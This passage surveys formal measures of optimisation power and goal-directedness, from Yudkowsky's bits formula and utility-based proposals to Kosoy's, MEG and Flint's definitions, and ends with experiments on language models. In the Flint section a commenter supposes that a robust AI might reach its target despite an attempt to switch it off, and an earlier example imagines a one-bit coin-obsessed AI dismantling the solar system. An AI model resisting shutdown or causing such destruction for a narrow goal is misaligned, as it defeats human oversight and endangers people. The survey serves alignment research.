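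The size of the space can inflate a score without making the task any harder. A third commenter imagined searching for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome, among either all programs smaller than one gigabyte or all programs smaller than ten gigabytes. Any program at least as short as the one found belongs to both sets, so moving to the larger set adds about 72 billion bits to the score for the same search and the same answer.

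The score in bits doesn't separate intelligence from other advantages. One commenter wrote that a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimisation power than Einstein. Yudkowsky accepts this because he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which depends on the resources an agent uses and the range of problems it can handle, not just on raw bits.

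### Low scores, lucky buttons and repeated runs

A very powerful agent can also have a tiny score. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The default probability of success is slightly over a half, since the coin might land on its edge, so the AI can score at most slightly less than one bit. That limit holds even if the AI vaporises the coin and then encloses a star in solar collectors to power endless checks that the coin is gone.

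Yudkowsky did not answer this example directly, but his essay suggests a possible reply. Given a utility function, he suggests, we can score a plan by the fraction of all possible plans with an expected utility at least as high. Few plans make heads as unlikely as the AI's does, so its plan could score many bits even though its outcome cannot. The example still shows a problem with using the outcome score as a safety limit. An agent capped at one bit could still take apart the solar system, because the formula covers only what the agent cares about.

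The coin is limited to one bit because it is nearly fair, not because it has only two outcomes. The discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes an example of a robot that tidies a room. The room is either tidy or untidy, and without the robot it would be tidy with a probability of only 1/2,048, so the robot exerts 11 bits of optimisation by tidying it.

A sceptic in the same discussion imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first seems to show vastly more optimisation power. Similarly, a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a person's score for getting one depends mostly on where they are.

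We can solve the button problem by choosing a default in which the buttons already exist. If the alternative to a deliberate choice is pressing one at random, the best world has a default probability of 1/2 and is worth 1 bit. The taco is worth 0 bits, since both buttons produce results at least as good as a taco. The best world gets an enormous number of bits only if we compare it with a universe in which nobody has built the button, and in that case most of the credit should go to whoever built it. The sceptic had anticipated this solution and thought it didn't remove the difficulty, because we would still need to know how likely tacos are in deserts.

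If we add scores across targets, a machine can raise its score by repeating the same task, which seems odd for a measure of power. A commenter gave the example of a machine that solves a toy with eight possible positions and always leaves it in the best one, which scores 3 bits. Solving the toy again brings the total to 6 bits.

The total is a reasonable record of work done, since two solved puzzles are two targets hit. To describe the machine itself, the commenter proposed using its expected score per run, but an estimate from only a few runs can mislead. Suppose a second machine reaches the second-best position twice and the best position once, for scores of 2, 2 and 3. Its average is 2.33 bits, but if it would reach the best position 99.99 per cent of the time in the long run, its expected score is just under 3. An agent that acts on the world only once, such as a person living one life,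 provides only one run from which to estimate.

### Choosing the default distribution

Most of these replies change the default, which the formula does not specify. Counting every conceivable outcome equally does not work. One reader pointed out that we could add a huge number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break in different ways. If all of these rank below the outcome in which physics continues as usual, then anything at all gets an enormous score for bringing about a universe with normal physics.

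If the default is instead somebody's beliefs, the score depends on whose beliefs are used. A critic of the formula objected that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer", because learning how an agent works makes its success less surprising and so seems to make the agent less of an optimiser.

The tidying robot example shows that this complaint is only partly right. The formula uses the probability that the room would be tidy *without* the robot, so someone who understands the robot perfectly still gives it 11 bits. But learning more about the room can raise or lower the score. If an observer becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy, and lowers the probability of its being tidy to one in a million, the score rises to about 20 bits. If the observer instead learns that a cleaner was due that morning and would have tidied the room with 90 per cent probability,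 the score falls to 0.15 bits.

The complaint is stronger when the observer knows everything. In a deterministic world, a perfectly informed observer knows exactly how the room would have looked without the robot. The default probability of a tidy room is then either 1, which gives a score of 0, or 0, which gives an infinite score. Intermediate scores such as 11 bits are possible only if the observer lacks some information or is averaging over different situations.

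A defender of the formula proposed replacing beliefs with a controlled experiment: set up the messy room, record what happens with the robot, then set the room up again without it. Repeating the run without the robot many times would give a frequency to use in place of anyone's opinion, but that frequency depends on what the experimenters allow to vary between repetitions, such as whether the cleaner comes in. The sceptic who thought up the two buttons called choosing the default "the entire problem", because knowing how likely a result is without the agent is already close to knowing how hard it is to achieve.

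In *Meaning and Agency*, Demski (2023) finds a further difficulty in Yudkowsky's favourite example. A friend is driving Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that the two of them will reach the airport. To measure the friend's optimisation power, we compare the journey with one in which the driver turns at random. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the airport in time, the friend exerts nearly 16 bits of optimisation power.

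Yudkowsky expects his friend to reach the airport whichever way the car turns, because he thinks the friend knows the way. A default of random turns leaves this belief out. If the default included it, on-time arrival might have a probability of 99 per cent and the friend would score almost zero bits. The default must therefore exclude the friend's competence but keep everything else Yudkowsky believes, including what he believes about the streets and the traffic.

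People can often do this intuitively. Demski suspects that a written procedure would need an "agency detector", because we have to decide what counts as part of the agent before we can forget it. If so, we can use the formula to measure the strength of an agent we have already identified, but not to find one. This matters most for a system such as a large neural network, where we may not know whether any part of it is pursuing a goal.

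A commenter on Demski's essay found the forgetting less troubling, because we can judge a friend's competence by comparing them with a typical person in the same position. That is a reasonable way to rank drivers, but it measures a different quantity. A typical local driver would probably reach the airport too, so the friend's 16 bits would shrink to a fraction of a bit.

The same commenter also suggested avoiding the deletion by comparing what happened with the average over every path the whole system could have taken. That average would include the optimiser's own path, but there would be so many aimless paths that it would barely affect the result. This still requires choosing how much weight to give each path, and the commenter accepted that optimisation is only meaningful relative to some expectation. Demski agreed that people make such comparisons with meaningful results, but doubted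 that a satisfying mathematical version could exist without already relying on a way to detect agents.

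## Measures that use utilities, and a proof that the obvious demands conflict

Because Yudkowsky's formula uses only a ranking of outcomes, it can give the same score to a nearly perfect result and a poor one. Suppose three flats are equally likely by default and the tenant gets the second-best, which scores 0.58 bits. The score is the same whether the flats have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, in which case the tenant has done nearly as well as possible, or 10, 1 and 0, in which case the tenant's flat is barely better than the worst.

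Alex Altair, who researches the theory of optimisation, noticed a similar problem in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). He imagined two optimisers that reach equally good outcomes and have the same default probability of doing at least that well. The second seems less impressive than the first if it missed a chance of something far better, and more impressive if it avoided something far worse. Yudkowsky's formula gives both optimisers the same score in either case.

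When results are uncertain, the formula can give the worse action a higher score. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, give an example with three equally likely outcomes whose utilities are 4, 3 and 0. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. Another gives an even chance of the best and the worst, for an expected utility of 2. The gamble scores 0.79 bits on average, compared with 0.58 for the safe action.

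In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests scoring a plan by how few plans have an expected utility at least as high. This would rank these two actions correctly, but it uses utilities only to order the plans, so a plan can get the same score whether it is slightly or vastly better than the next-best plan.

### Three attempts to include utilities

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, their earlier review, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried replacing the share of default *probability* on outcomes at least as good as x with the share of default *expected utility* that comes from those outcomes. They measured each utility from the worst outcome, w:

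OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)·(u(y) − u(w)), over all y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)·(u(y) − u(w)), over all y ]

Here p is the default distribution. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the score unchanged.

This formula does not solve the problem of the three flats. The worst flat contributes nothing to either sum, so the second-best of three always scores 0 bits, whatever its utility. The best flat scores 0.93 bits when the utilities are 10, 9 and 0 but only 0.14 when they are 10, 1 and 0, so the tenant gets less credit for choosing it when the alternatives are worse.

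MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the formula for another reason: its score depends on outcomes that cannot happen. Adding a terrible outcome with a probability of zero raises the score, although they wrote that it could make the score arbitrarily low. For example, the best of three flats with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 scores 0.93 bits, but adding an impossible flat with a utility of −1,000 raises that to 1.58 bits. As the impossible flat gets worse, the differences between the real flats become relatively small, and the score approaches Yudkowsky's original one, which ignores utilities.

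A commenter proposed measuring utilities from the default average instead of from the worst outcome, so that someone who turns $1,000 into $1 million gets more credit than someone who had $1 million all along. But the formula divides by the average utility of the default outcomes, which would then be zero.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth connected utility with bits in a different way, through the length of descriptions. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable outcomes, using about log₂(1/r) bits for an outcome of probability r. Wentworth showed that we can turn any utility function over a finite set of outcomes into a probability distribution:

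r(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(y), over all y

An agent that maximises expected utility therefore also minimises the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome with the code that is optimal for r.

For a fair coin with a utility of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the formula gives heads a probability of 2/3 and tails 1/3, so describing heads takes 0.58 bits and tails 1.58. Describing the result of a fair flip takes 1.08 bits on average. An action that makes heads 90 per cent likely reduces the average to 0.68, saving 0.4 bits.

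Expected utility also rises by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. The two figures match because every extra unit of utility saves exactly one bit. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change what the agent wants, but the same action then saves 4 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept the equivalence but conclude that it does not provide a useful measure of optimisation power.

Altair's attempt in 2012 measured optimisation at each moment, by how fast expected utility was changing. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimisation power to produce exponential growth, because he thought it natural for optimisers to improve themselves and get better and better returns. His tentative formula was

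OP = (rate of change of expected utility) ÷ |expected utility|

If expected utility is 100 and rising by 10 a year, the score is 0.1 per year. Adding 900 to every utility doesn't change what the agent does, but it lowers the score to 0.01 per year. If expected utility is zero, the formula divides by zero.

Altair thought utility might have a real zero, the point where an optimiser has no resources, because every optimiser needs them. He was less comfortable with the absolute value, which he called "totally ad hoc". A commenter also doubted the demand for exponential growth, because an agent's utility may grow exponentially as a result of the agent becoming more powerful, in which case its optimisation power should rise too. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) calls Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

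### Six demands and what they imply

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed what a good measure should do before looking for one. Their measure takes the default distribution p, the distribution q that results from an action, and a utility function u. They made six formal demands:

1. Continuity: a small change in p, q or u never makes the score jump.
2. Scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
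3. Translation: adding the same constant to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. Zero: the score is 0 if the action leaves expected utility where it was.
5. Monotonicity: for a given default, a result with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Linearity: a lottery between two results scores the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Linearity lets us score each outcome separately and then average the scores, as information theory does with the surprise of each event. Yudkowsky's formula meets the scaling, translation and linearity demands but fails the other three. For example, it is not continuous, because if the tenant comes to like the second-best of three flats exactly as much as the best, the score for the best drops suddenly from 1.58 bits to 0.58.

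MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added an informal seventh demand, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". By "interesting", they meant that it should give insights that would be hard to get directly from utility functions, so a measure that just reports expected utility fails.

The six formal demands imply such a measure. The proof begins with linearity, which implies that the score of any uncertain result is the average of f(x) over its outcomes, where f(x) is the score of getting outcome x with certainty.

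Now take the tenant for whom a middling flat is worth exactly as much as a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. The flat and the gamble must also have the same score. If one of the two options scored higher, we could make that option very slightly worse. By continuity it would still have the higher score, but it would now have the lower expected utility, which monotonicity forbids. Therefore

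f(middling) = 0.6·f(best) + 0.4·f(worst)

The same argument works for every outcome between the best and the worst, so f increases linearly with utility: f(x) = a·u(x) + b for some positive a.

The zero demand determines b. Leaving the default as it is must score 0, so b equals −a times the default's expected utility. Writing E for expected utility, we get

OP = a·(E under q − E under p)

The number a can depend on the default and the utility function but not on the action. Under the scaling demand, a must halve when every utility doubles. One valid choice for a is 1 divided by the difference between the best and worst utilities. The coin action then scores (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0), or 0.4.

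For any choice of a, an action that gains twice as much expected utility as another from the same starting point scores twice as much. The six formal demands are therefore compatible (excluding agents who are indifferent between all outcomes), but they leave little room for an interesting measure. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result "moderately strong evidence", rather than proof, that no measure can meet all seven, because a subtler choice of a might still be useful.

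A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested two measures that use utilities. The first divides the gain in expected utility by the standard deviation of utility under the default. The second divides the gain by the largest gain possible, so a perfect result scores 1. Both give the coin action 0.8. The second is fragile because adding an impossible outcome with a utility of 100 would reduce the score to 0.004. The first avoids this problem but is undefined if the default outcome is certain. The commenter thought that anyone who wants to include utilities should give up on measuring optimisation in bits.

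Another reader questioned the monotonicity and zero demands. Suppose someone wants to maximise their income and can either take a menial job or rob somebody at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher under monotonicity, even though the robbery may be much harder to carry out. Someone defending the demands agreed that measuring difficulty was reasonable, but suggested that we may want to credit only *useful* optimisation. This is the same disagreement as the one over power and effort. The theorem applies only to measures of how desirable a result is, so it does not rule out a good measure of difficulty.

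### Garrabrant's measure

*Optimisation Measures* also includes a proposal from Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents. He drops linearity. His idea is to measure how much an action would have to disturb the world to do as well as it did. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use KL divergence to measure disturbance:

OP = the smallest D(p‖p′), over all distributions p′ with at least as high an expected utility as q

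Taking the minimum excludes wasted effort from the score. Suppose the action that makes heads 90 per cent likely also fixes the result of a second coin that nobody cares about. The total disturbance is larger, but the score stays the same because a smaller disturbance would have made heads just as likely.

With only two outcomes, the smallest sufficient disturbance is the one that makes heads exactly 90 per cent likely. The formula puts the default first, which gives about 0.74 bits. Putting the result first gives about 0.53, as it did for the world-saving switch. The choice matters much more as success approaches certainty:

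| Chance of heads | Yudkowsky's measure, on average | Garrabrant's measure, default first | Garrabrant's measure, result first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 bits | 0.74 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.99 bits | 2.33 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | infinite | 1 bit |

Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.5 bits for leaving the coin alone, because heads scores 1 bit and comes up half the time. Subtracting the 0.5 would bring this score to zero, but the gamble would still outscore the better safe action, because both scores would fall by the same amount.

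With the default first, Garrabrant's measure gives an infinite score to anyone who turns a coin heads up. Each tenfold cut in the chance of tails adds about 1.7 bits, so once tails is rare, the score mostly reflects how reliable the action is. This might suit an engineer comparing two safety systems, but it is a strange way to describe a trivial act. With the result first, certain heads scores 1 bit, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure, and no certain outcome can score higher this way than on Yudkowsky's. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that other measures of disturbance are possible but do not discuss reversing the order.

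The coin also shows that the measure violates linearity. Suppose someone tosses another fair coin to decide whether to carry out the 90 per cent action or do nothing, so heads has a 70 per cent chance. Linearity would require a score of 0.37 bits, halfway between 0 and 0.74, but the measure gives only 0.13. So we can't score heads and tails separately and take the average. To score an action after seeing heads, we also have to know how likely the action made heads.

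Garrabrant's proposal covers only improvements. For actions that lower expected utility, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract the smallest disturbance that would make the *result* as good as the default again. An action that cuts the chance of heads to 10 per cent scores −0.53 bits, while the opposite improvement, to 90 per cent, scores 0.74. Guaranteeing tails scores −1, while guaranteeing heads scores infinity.

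They state that the combined measure meets every formal demand except linearity, but the part that measures losses also breaks monotonicity. Suppose the default has an expected utility of 2, and the possible outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 4. An action that guarantees the outcome worth 1 scores −0.58 bits. An action with an 80 per cent chance of 0 and a 20 per cent chance of 4 scores better, at −0.28 bits, even though its expected utility is only 0.8. The guaranteed outcome scores worse because restoring the default's expected utility means moving a third of the probability to an outcome that the action had ruled out.

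They also mention an alternative that measures deliberate harm by the smallest disturbance of the default that would do at least as much damage. This measure depends only on expected utility, so it keeps monotonicity. Cutting the chance of heads to 10 per cent then scores −0.74, and guaranteeing tails scores minus infinity.

### Does optimisation need utilities at all?

Altair later changed his mind about the objection he raised in 2012. In the comments on both of MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's essays, he argues that optimisation only means moving up an ordering. He describes maximising a utility function as one kind of optimisation, with additional structure that agents need when their actions have uncertain results. In his view, gradient descent and natural selection don't need that structure because they never have to choose between gambles.

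*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that a ranking of states is too limited for most real environments, because their outcomes are uncertain. In its example, one agent has an even chance of reaching the best or the third-best state, while another reaches the second-best state 99 per cent of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. We can't tell which agent optimises better from the ranking alone.

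According to the essay, scoring the states in bits and taking averages turns the ranking into a value function whose values come from the default probabilities. If four states are equally likely by default, the first agent averages more than the second, 1.21 bits to 0.99. If the default probabilities are instead 40, 10, 40 and 10 per cent, from best to worst, the second agent averages more, 0.99 bits to 0.74, even though the preferences are the same.

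The essay also points out that, even in a deterministic environment, somebody has to choose when to measure a system that keeps running. We can't average its positions in a ranking over time, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one state is than another. Using its worst or median position would be another arbitrary choice. Requiring every step to be an improvement would exclude a system that accepts a temporary setback for a larger gain. A comment on the essay proposes looking only at the final state, on the view that how good the later states are makes the earlier ones irrelevant, but this leaves open which state counts as final if the system never stops.

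Altair's definition can therefore identify movement up a ranking without utilities, but comparing the strength of two optimisers with uncertain results usually requires utilities. A ranking is still enough whenever one optimiser is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of the ranking or better. For example, anyone who prefers heads will agree that a 90 per cent chance of heads is better than a 50 per cent chance, whatever utilities they assign to heads and tails.

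MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledge that the search for a separate measure may be misguided, because utility functions may already measure optimisation directly, whereas probabilities do not directly measure information. They also suggest that in following the analogy with information theory they may have put form over substance, and that a clear practical use might be a better guide to the right definition. They leave to others the mathematical question of how a measure should combine the scores of successive optimisation events.

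## Measuring the agent instead of the outcome

The measures so far score an outcome, or the odds of several outcomes, against preferences specified in advance. But a tenant who gets the best flat may have been lucky, and an onlooker may not know which flat the tenant wanted. Some researchers therefore study the agent's **policy**, the rule for what it would do in every situation it could face. Others look for signs of optimisation in how a whole system behaves when disturbed.

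### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, asked whether someone who knows only an agent's policy can tell whether the agent has a goal and what it is. Testing whether the policy is the best possible for some utility function and some prior (a set of starting beliefs about the world) doesn't help, because every policy passes, as Shah argued. If a machine types meaningless letters, we can invent a utility function that rewards exactly those letters in that order, or a prior under which typing anything else leads to disaster.

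Kosoy's definition makes us pay for such inventions. Write C(π) for the complexity of a policy π, C(U) for the complexity of a utility function U, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) for the KL divergence between a standard prior ζ₀, which favours simple worlds, and the prior ζ that we attribute to the agent. The policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can find some U and ζ for which every policy π′ that achieves as much expected utility satisfies

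C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

So g is the number of bits in the simplest equally good policy, minus the bits needed to specify the goal and the prior. Suppose it takes 2,000 bits to state the rules of chess and the aim of winning, the standard prior needs no adjustment, and a 50,000-bit chess engine is the simplest policy that wins as often as it does. The engine's g is then at least 48,000.

Suppose we claim that the engine's goal is to make exactly the moves it makes. Stating that goal requires describing the whole policy, which takes about 50,000 bits. The engine achieves the goal perfectly, but describing the engine also takes 50,000 bits, so g is about zero. A prior on which every other move brings disaster fails in the same way, because it has to contain the list of moves and so lies far from the standard prior.

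One reader objected that any way of shortening the utility function would also shorten the policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that this is true of the invented goals, which is why they score nothing. A policy scores highly only if some other, much shorter goal also accounts for it.

The result depends on what counts as complexity. If C were only the length of a program, the chess engine would score almost nothing, because the student's short chess program would play at least as well with unlimited computing power. Kosoy therefore gave a version that also counts running time and memory, as well as the time and memory needed to produce the policy, which for a neural network would be its training. This version uses the logarithm of each time, so a search through 2³⁰ possibilities adds about 30 bits, the same as writing a 30-bit answer into the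 program. Someone still has to choose how much weight each resource gets.

Kosoy first thought the definition could not work without these penalties, then found that it could. The standard prior is a mixture of every world a computer could simulate, and no computer can calculate it exactly. The short instruction "do whatever is best given this prior" is therefore not a program anyone can run.

Kosoy remarks that, with the goal and prior fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power with policies in place of outcomes. Suppose each policy has a default probability of about 2^−C, where C is its complexity, so that simple policies are likely and complex ones rare. The chance of drawing a policy at least as good as π then comes mostly from the simplest one that qualifies. If that policy has complexity C*, the optimisation power is about −log₂(2^−C*) = C*, while g is C* minus the complexity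 of the goal and prior, so the two differ only by a constant.

Measuring policies instead of outcomes reduces much of the problem of luck. A policy's expected utility is an average over all the worlds the prior allows, so one lucky result adds little. Kosoy also thinks one can prove that a random process will rarely produce a policy with a high g. Changing the programming language used to measure complexity shifts g by at most a constant, but it can radically change the Legg–Hutter score, an older measure of intelligence.

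Finding out *which* goal an agent has is harder, because two utility functions can have the same best policy, and then no amount of observation will distinguish them. Kosoy aimed only to show that if two goals both give a policy a high score, acting on either would serve the other nearly as well, so it wouldn't matter which one we picked. She later thought her formal statement of this was false, though a variant might hold.

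In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy proposed a successor called ADAM, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure. It looks for the interpretation of a policy that best combines success at the supposed goal with simplicity. Kosoy describes the score as roughly how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to its agency. She does not expect to find a unique utility function for everything, since there is no natural way to assign one to a rock, but she hopes that the goal becomes clearer as the score rises. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that nobody can infer a utility function from behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees, but her first conjecture about when the goal is unique was false as stated. Nobody can calculate ADAM for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program that produces a given behaviour.

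### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that researchers can calculate, at least in small worlds. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. The measure, **maximum entropy goal-directedness** (MEG), is how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by supposing that it acts at random.

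To make predictions from a goal, we need to know how competent the agent is, because a clumsy agent can have a goal too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build a whole family of model agents, one for each level of success. Each model is as random as it can be while still reaching its level, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and the competence. For a single decision, the model chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β predicts the real agent best:

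MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln m(a) − ln(1/n)]

Here a is the action the agent takes, m(a) is the probability the model gave to that action, and n is the number of available actions. If an agent makes several decisions, the measure is the sum of the values for each decision.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best model has β = ln 2, about 0.69, which makes it choose the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

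MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if we add a constant to every utility or multiply every utility by the same nonzero number. The score runs from 0 for random behaviour up to the sum of ln n over all decisions, which an agent reaches if it always takes the uniquely best action. It is always 0 for a utility function whose value the agent's actions cannot affect.

Another theorem covers agents whose actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. Such an agent scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. An observer can therefore look for evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for long-term outcomes.

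If the goal is unknown, we can calculate the score for every utility function in some class and keep the highest. The researchers tested this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must walk along a cliff to a goal square while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They took good policies and replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of the moves with random ones. The score fell towards zero as the randomness increased, for both the real goal and the best-fitting one.

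They then made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four, and measured an optimal policy each time. The score for the real goal fell, because more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always walked to the nearest goal squares, as it would if those squares were its only goal.

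MEG measures how far a goal explains behaviour, which can be very different from how much the agent achieves. Suppose a mouse always heads for the cheese but a cat stops it 99 times in 100. The mouse still scores the full 0.69 nats, or one bit, because the goal predicts every move. Its optimisation power averages only 0.01 × log₂ 200, or about 0.08 bits, because a mouse that picked a direction at random would get the cheese once in 200 attempts. Without a correction, MEG also gives a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time the same score, 0.19 nats, as one that heads for it 80 per cent of the time, since a negative β predicts the avoidance equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a minus sign if the agent does worse than chance.

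The result also depends on which variables the utility function may refer to. If it can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as with the typing machine. Kosoy avoids this by penalising complicated goals. MacDermott and colleagues exclude actions from the utility function, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The score will be misleadingly low if an observer leaves out the variable the agent is optimising. They therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for a goal, and a low score as a lack of evidence.

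Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, which may take far too much computation if the environment is complicated. The score can also change sharply with circumstances, so two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different places and get completely different scores.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a maze without cheese, where a mouse searching for cheese behaves just like one wandering about. This is not much of a problem for MEG if its score measures evidence of goal-directedness, because the maze provides none.

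Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or cheese within the next minute. It would make the same run with any of these goals. We could swap the cheese for cream cheese or delay the meal, but each experiment distinguishes only the goals it was designed to distinguish, and in a rich environment there are always more possible goals to test.

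Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it in the same way. The known methods for solving such problems need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this makes the calculation hard but doesn't show that the mice have no goals. They conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system.

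### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an **optimising system** without having to attribute a goal to anyone. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes everything involved, so builders, bricks and building site together form one optimising system. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders will put it back up.

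Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It minimises (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1. The slope there is 4 × 1 × (1 − 2) = −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004. Suppose someone interrupts the program and changes the estimate to 5. The slope is now 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, and the program still converges to 1.414. Most software would give a wrong answer or crash if someone overwrote a variable in use.

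The program's basin of attraction is smaller than Flint suggests when he describes it as recovering from any number. If someone changes the estimate to 100, the next one is about −3,900 and the numbers then grow without limit. Changing it to −1 leads to the *negative* square root.

The definition excludes Filan's bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because a push moves it permanently into a new orbit. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver that keeps its owner's bank balance high is an optimiser. The person and the economy together form an optimising system, but such a system need not divide into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A tree, for example, grows to full size even after someone cuts it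 down to the stump, but no single part of it directs the growth.

Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state was, while Flint looks mainly at what the system can withstand. These approaches can give different results. If a ball can start at any of 1,024 places in a valley and always rolls to the lowest one, counting places gives 10 bits. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom leaves the basin and the target unchanged, so the count is still 10 bits, but the ball will now reach the bottom even if someone builds a wall across the slope. Flint regards the system with the robot as the stronger optimiser.

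He offers no number for this strength, and it is hard to see how to get one. The robot can deal with walls, but changing a single bit in its memory might disable it, which is not a danger for a ball on its own. To say which system is more robust overall, we would have to decide how much each kind of disturbance matters. One reader asked whether a system still counts if its target includes all but one of its possible states, and suggested measuring power by the ratio of the target's size to the size of the whole state space. Expressed in bits, this would amount to Yudkowsky's formula with the whole space as the set of possible outcomes.

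Flint also asks how easily a small change would give the system a different target. Editing a few memory cells could make the robot carry the ball to the top of the hill. Someone would have to edit the DNA in all of a tree's cells at once to change the shape of its leaves.

Critics have found the definition both too wide and too narrow. *Defining optimization* lists simple attractors, such as the ball in the valley, among the difficult cases, since people usually reserve the word "optimisation" for something surprising or impressive. A reviewer of Flint's essay noted that the definition also covers epidemics and runaway global warming. The reviewer thought it left out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The reviewer also objected to dividing states into targets and non-targets, because most goals allow degrees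 of success.

Flint's definition can also miss programs that clearly optimise. For example, a program can minimise a function by solving an equation for the point where the slope is zero. Because it goes straight to the answer, there is no gradual movement towards a target to disturb. The definition therefore works best for systems that act over time. Another commenter pointed out that these systems matter for safety because an attempt to switch an AI off is also a disturbance, and a sufficiently robust system might reach its target anyway.

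### Experiments on language models

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in language models, though not with Kosoy's or Flint's definitions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result)

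A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly. If random choices build towers averaging 15 cm and a model using all its skill would reach 17 cm, it scores 0.5 for reaching 16 cm.

The tasks use three to five simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one of them, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. To find out how well the model can measure, the researchers gave it a separate test in which it only had to report the height of a single block. They then used its errors on that test to simulate 10,000 towers built by a model that measures just as carefully when building a tower.

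In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and the model had a 20 per cent chance of receiving an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia along with the result. The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

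Most models fell short of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Both scored very highly on the task with random disturbances, although neither did it perfectly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower on goal-directedness because they were nearly perfect at building an arrangement they were given, but no better than the others when they also had to plan it.

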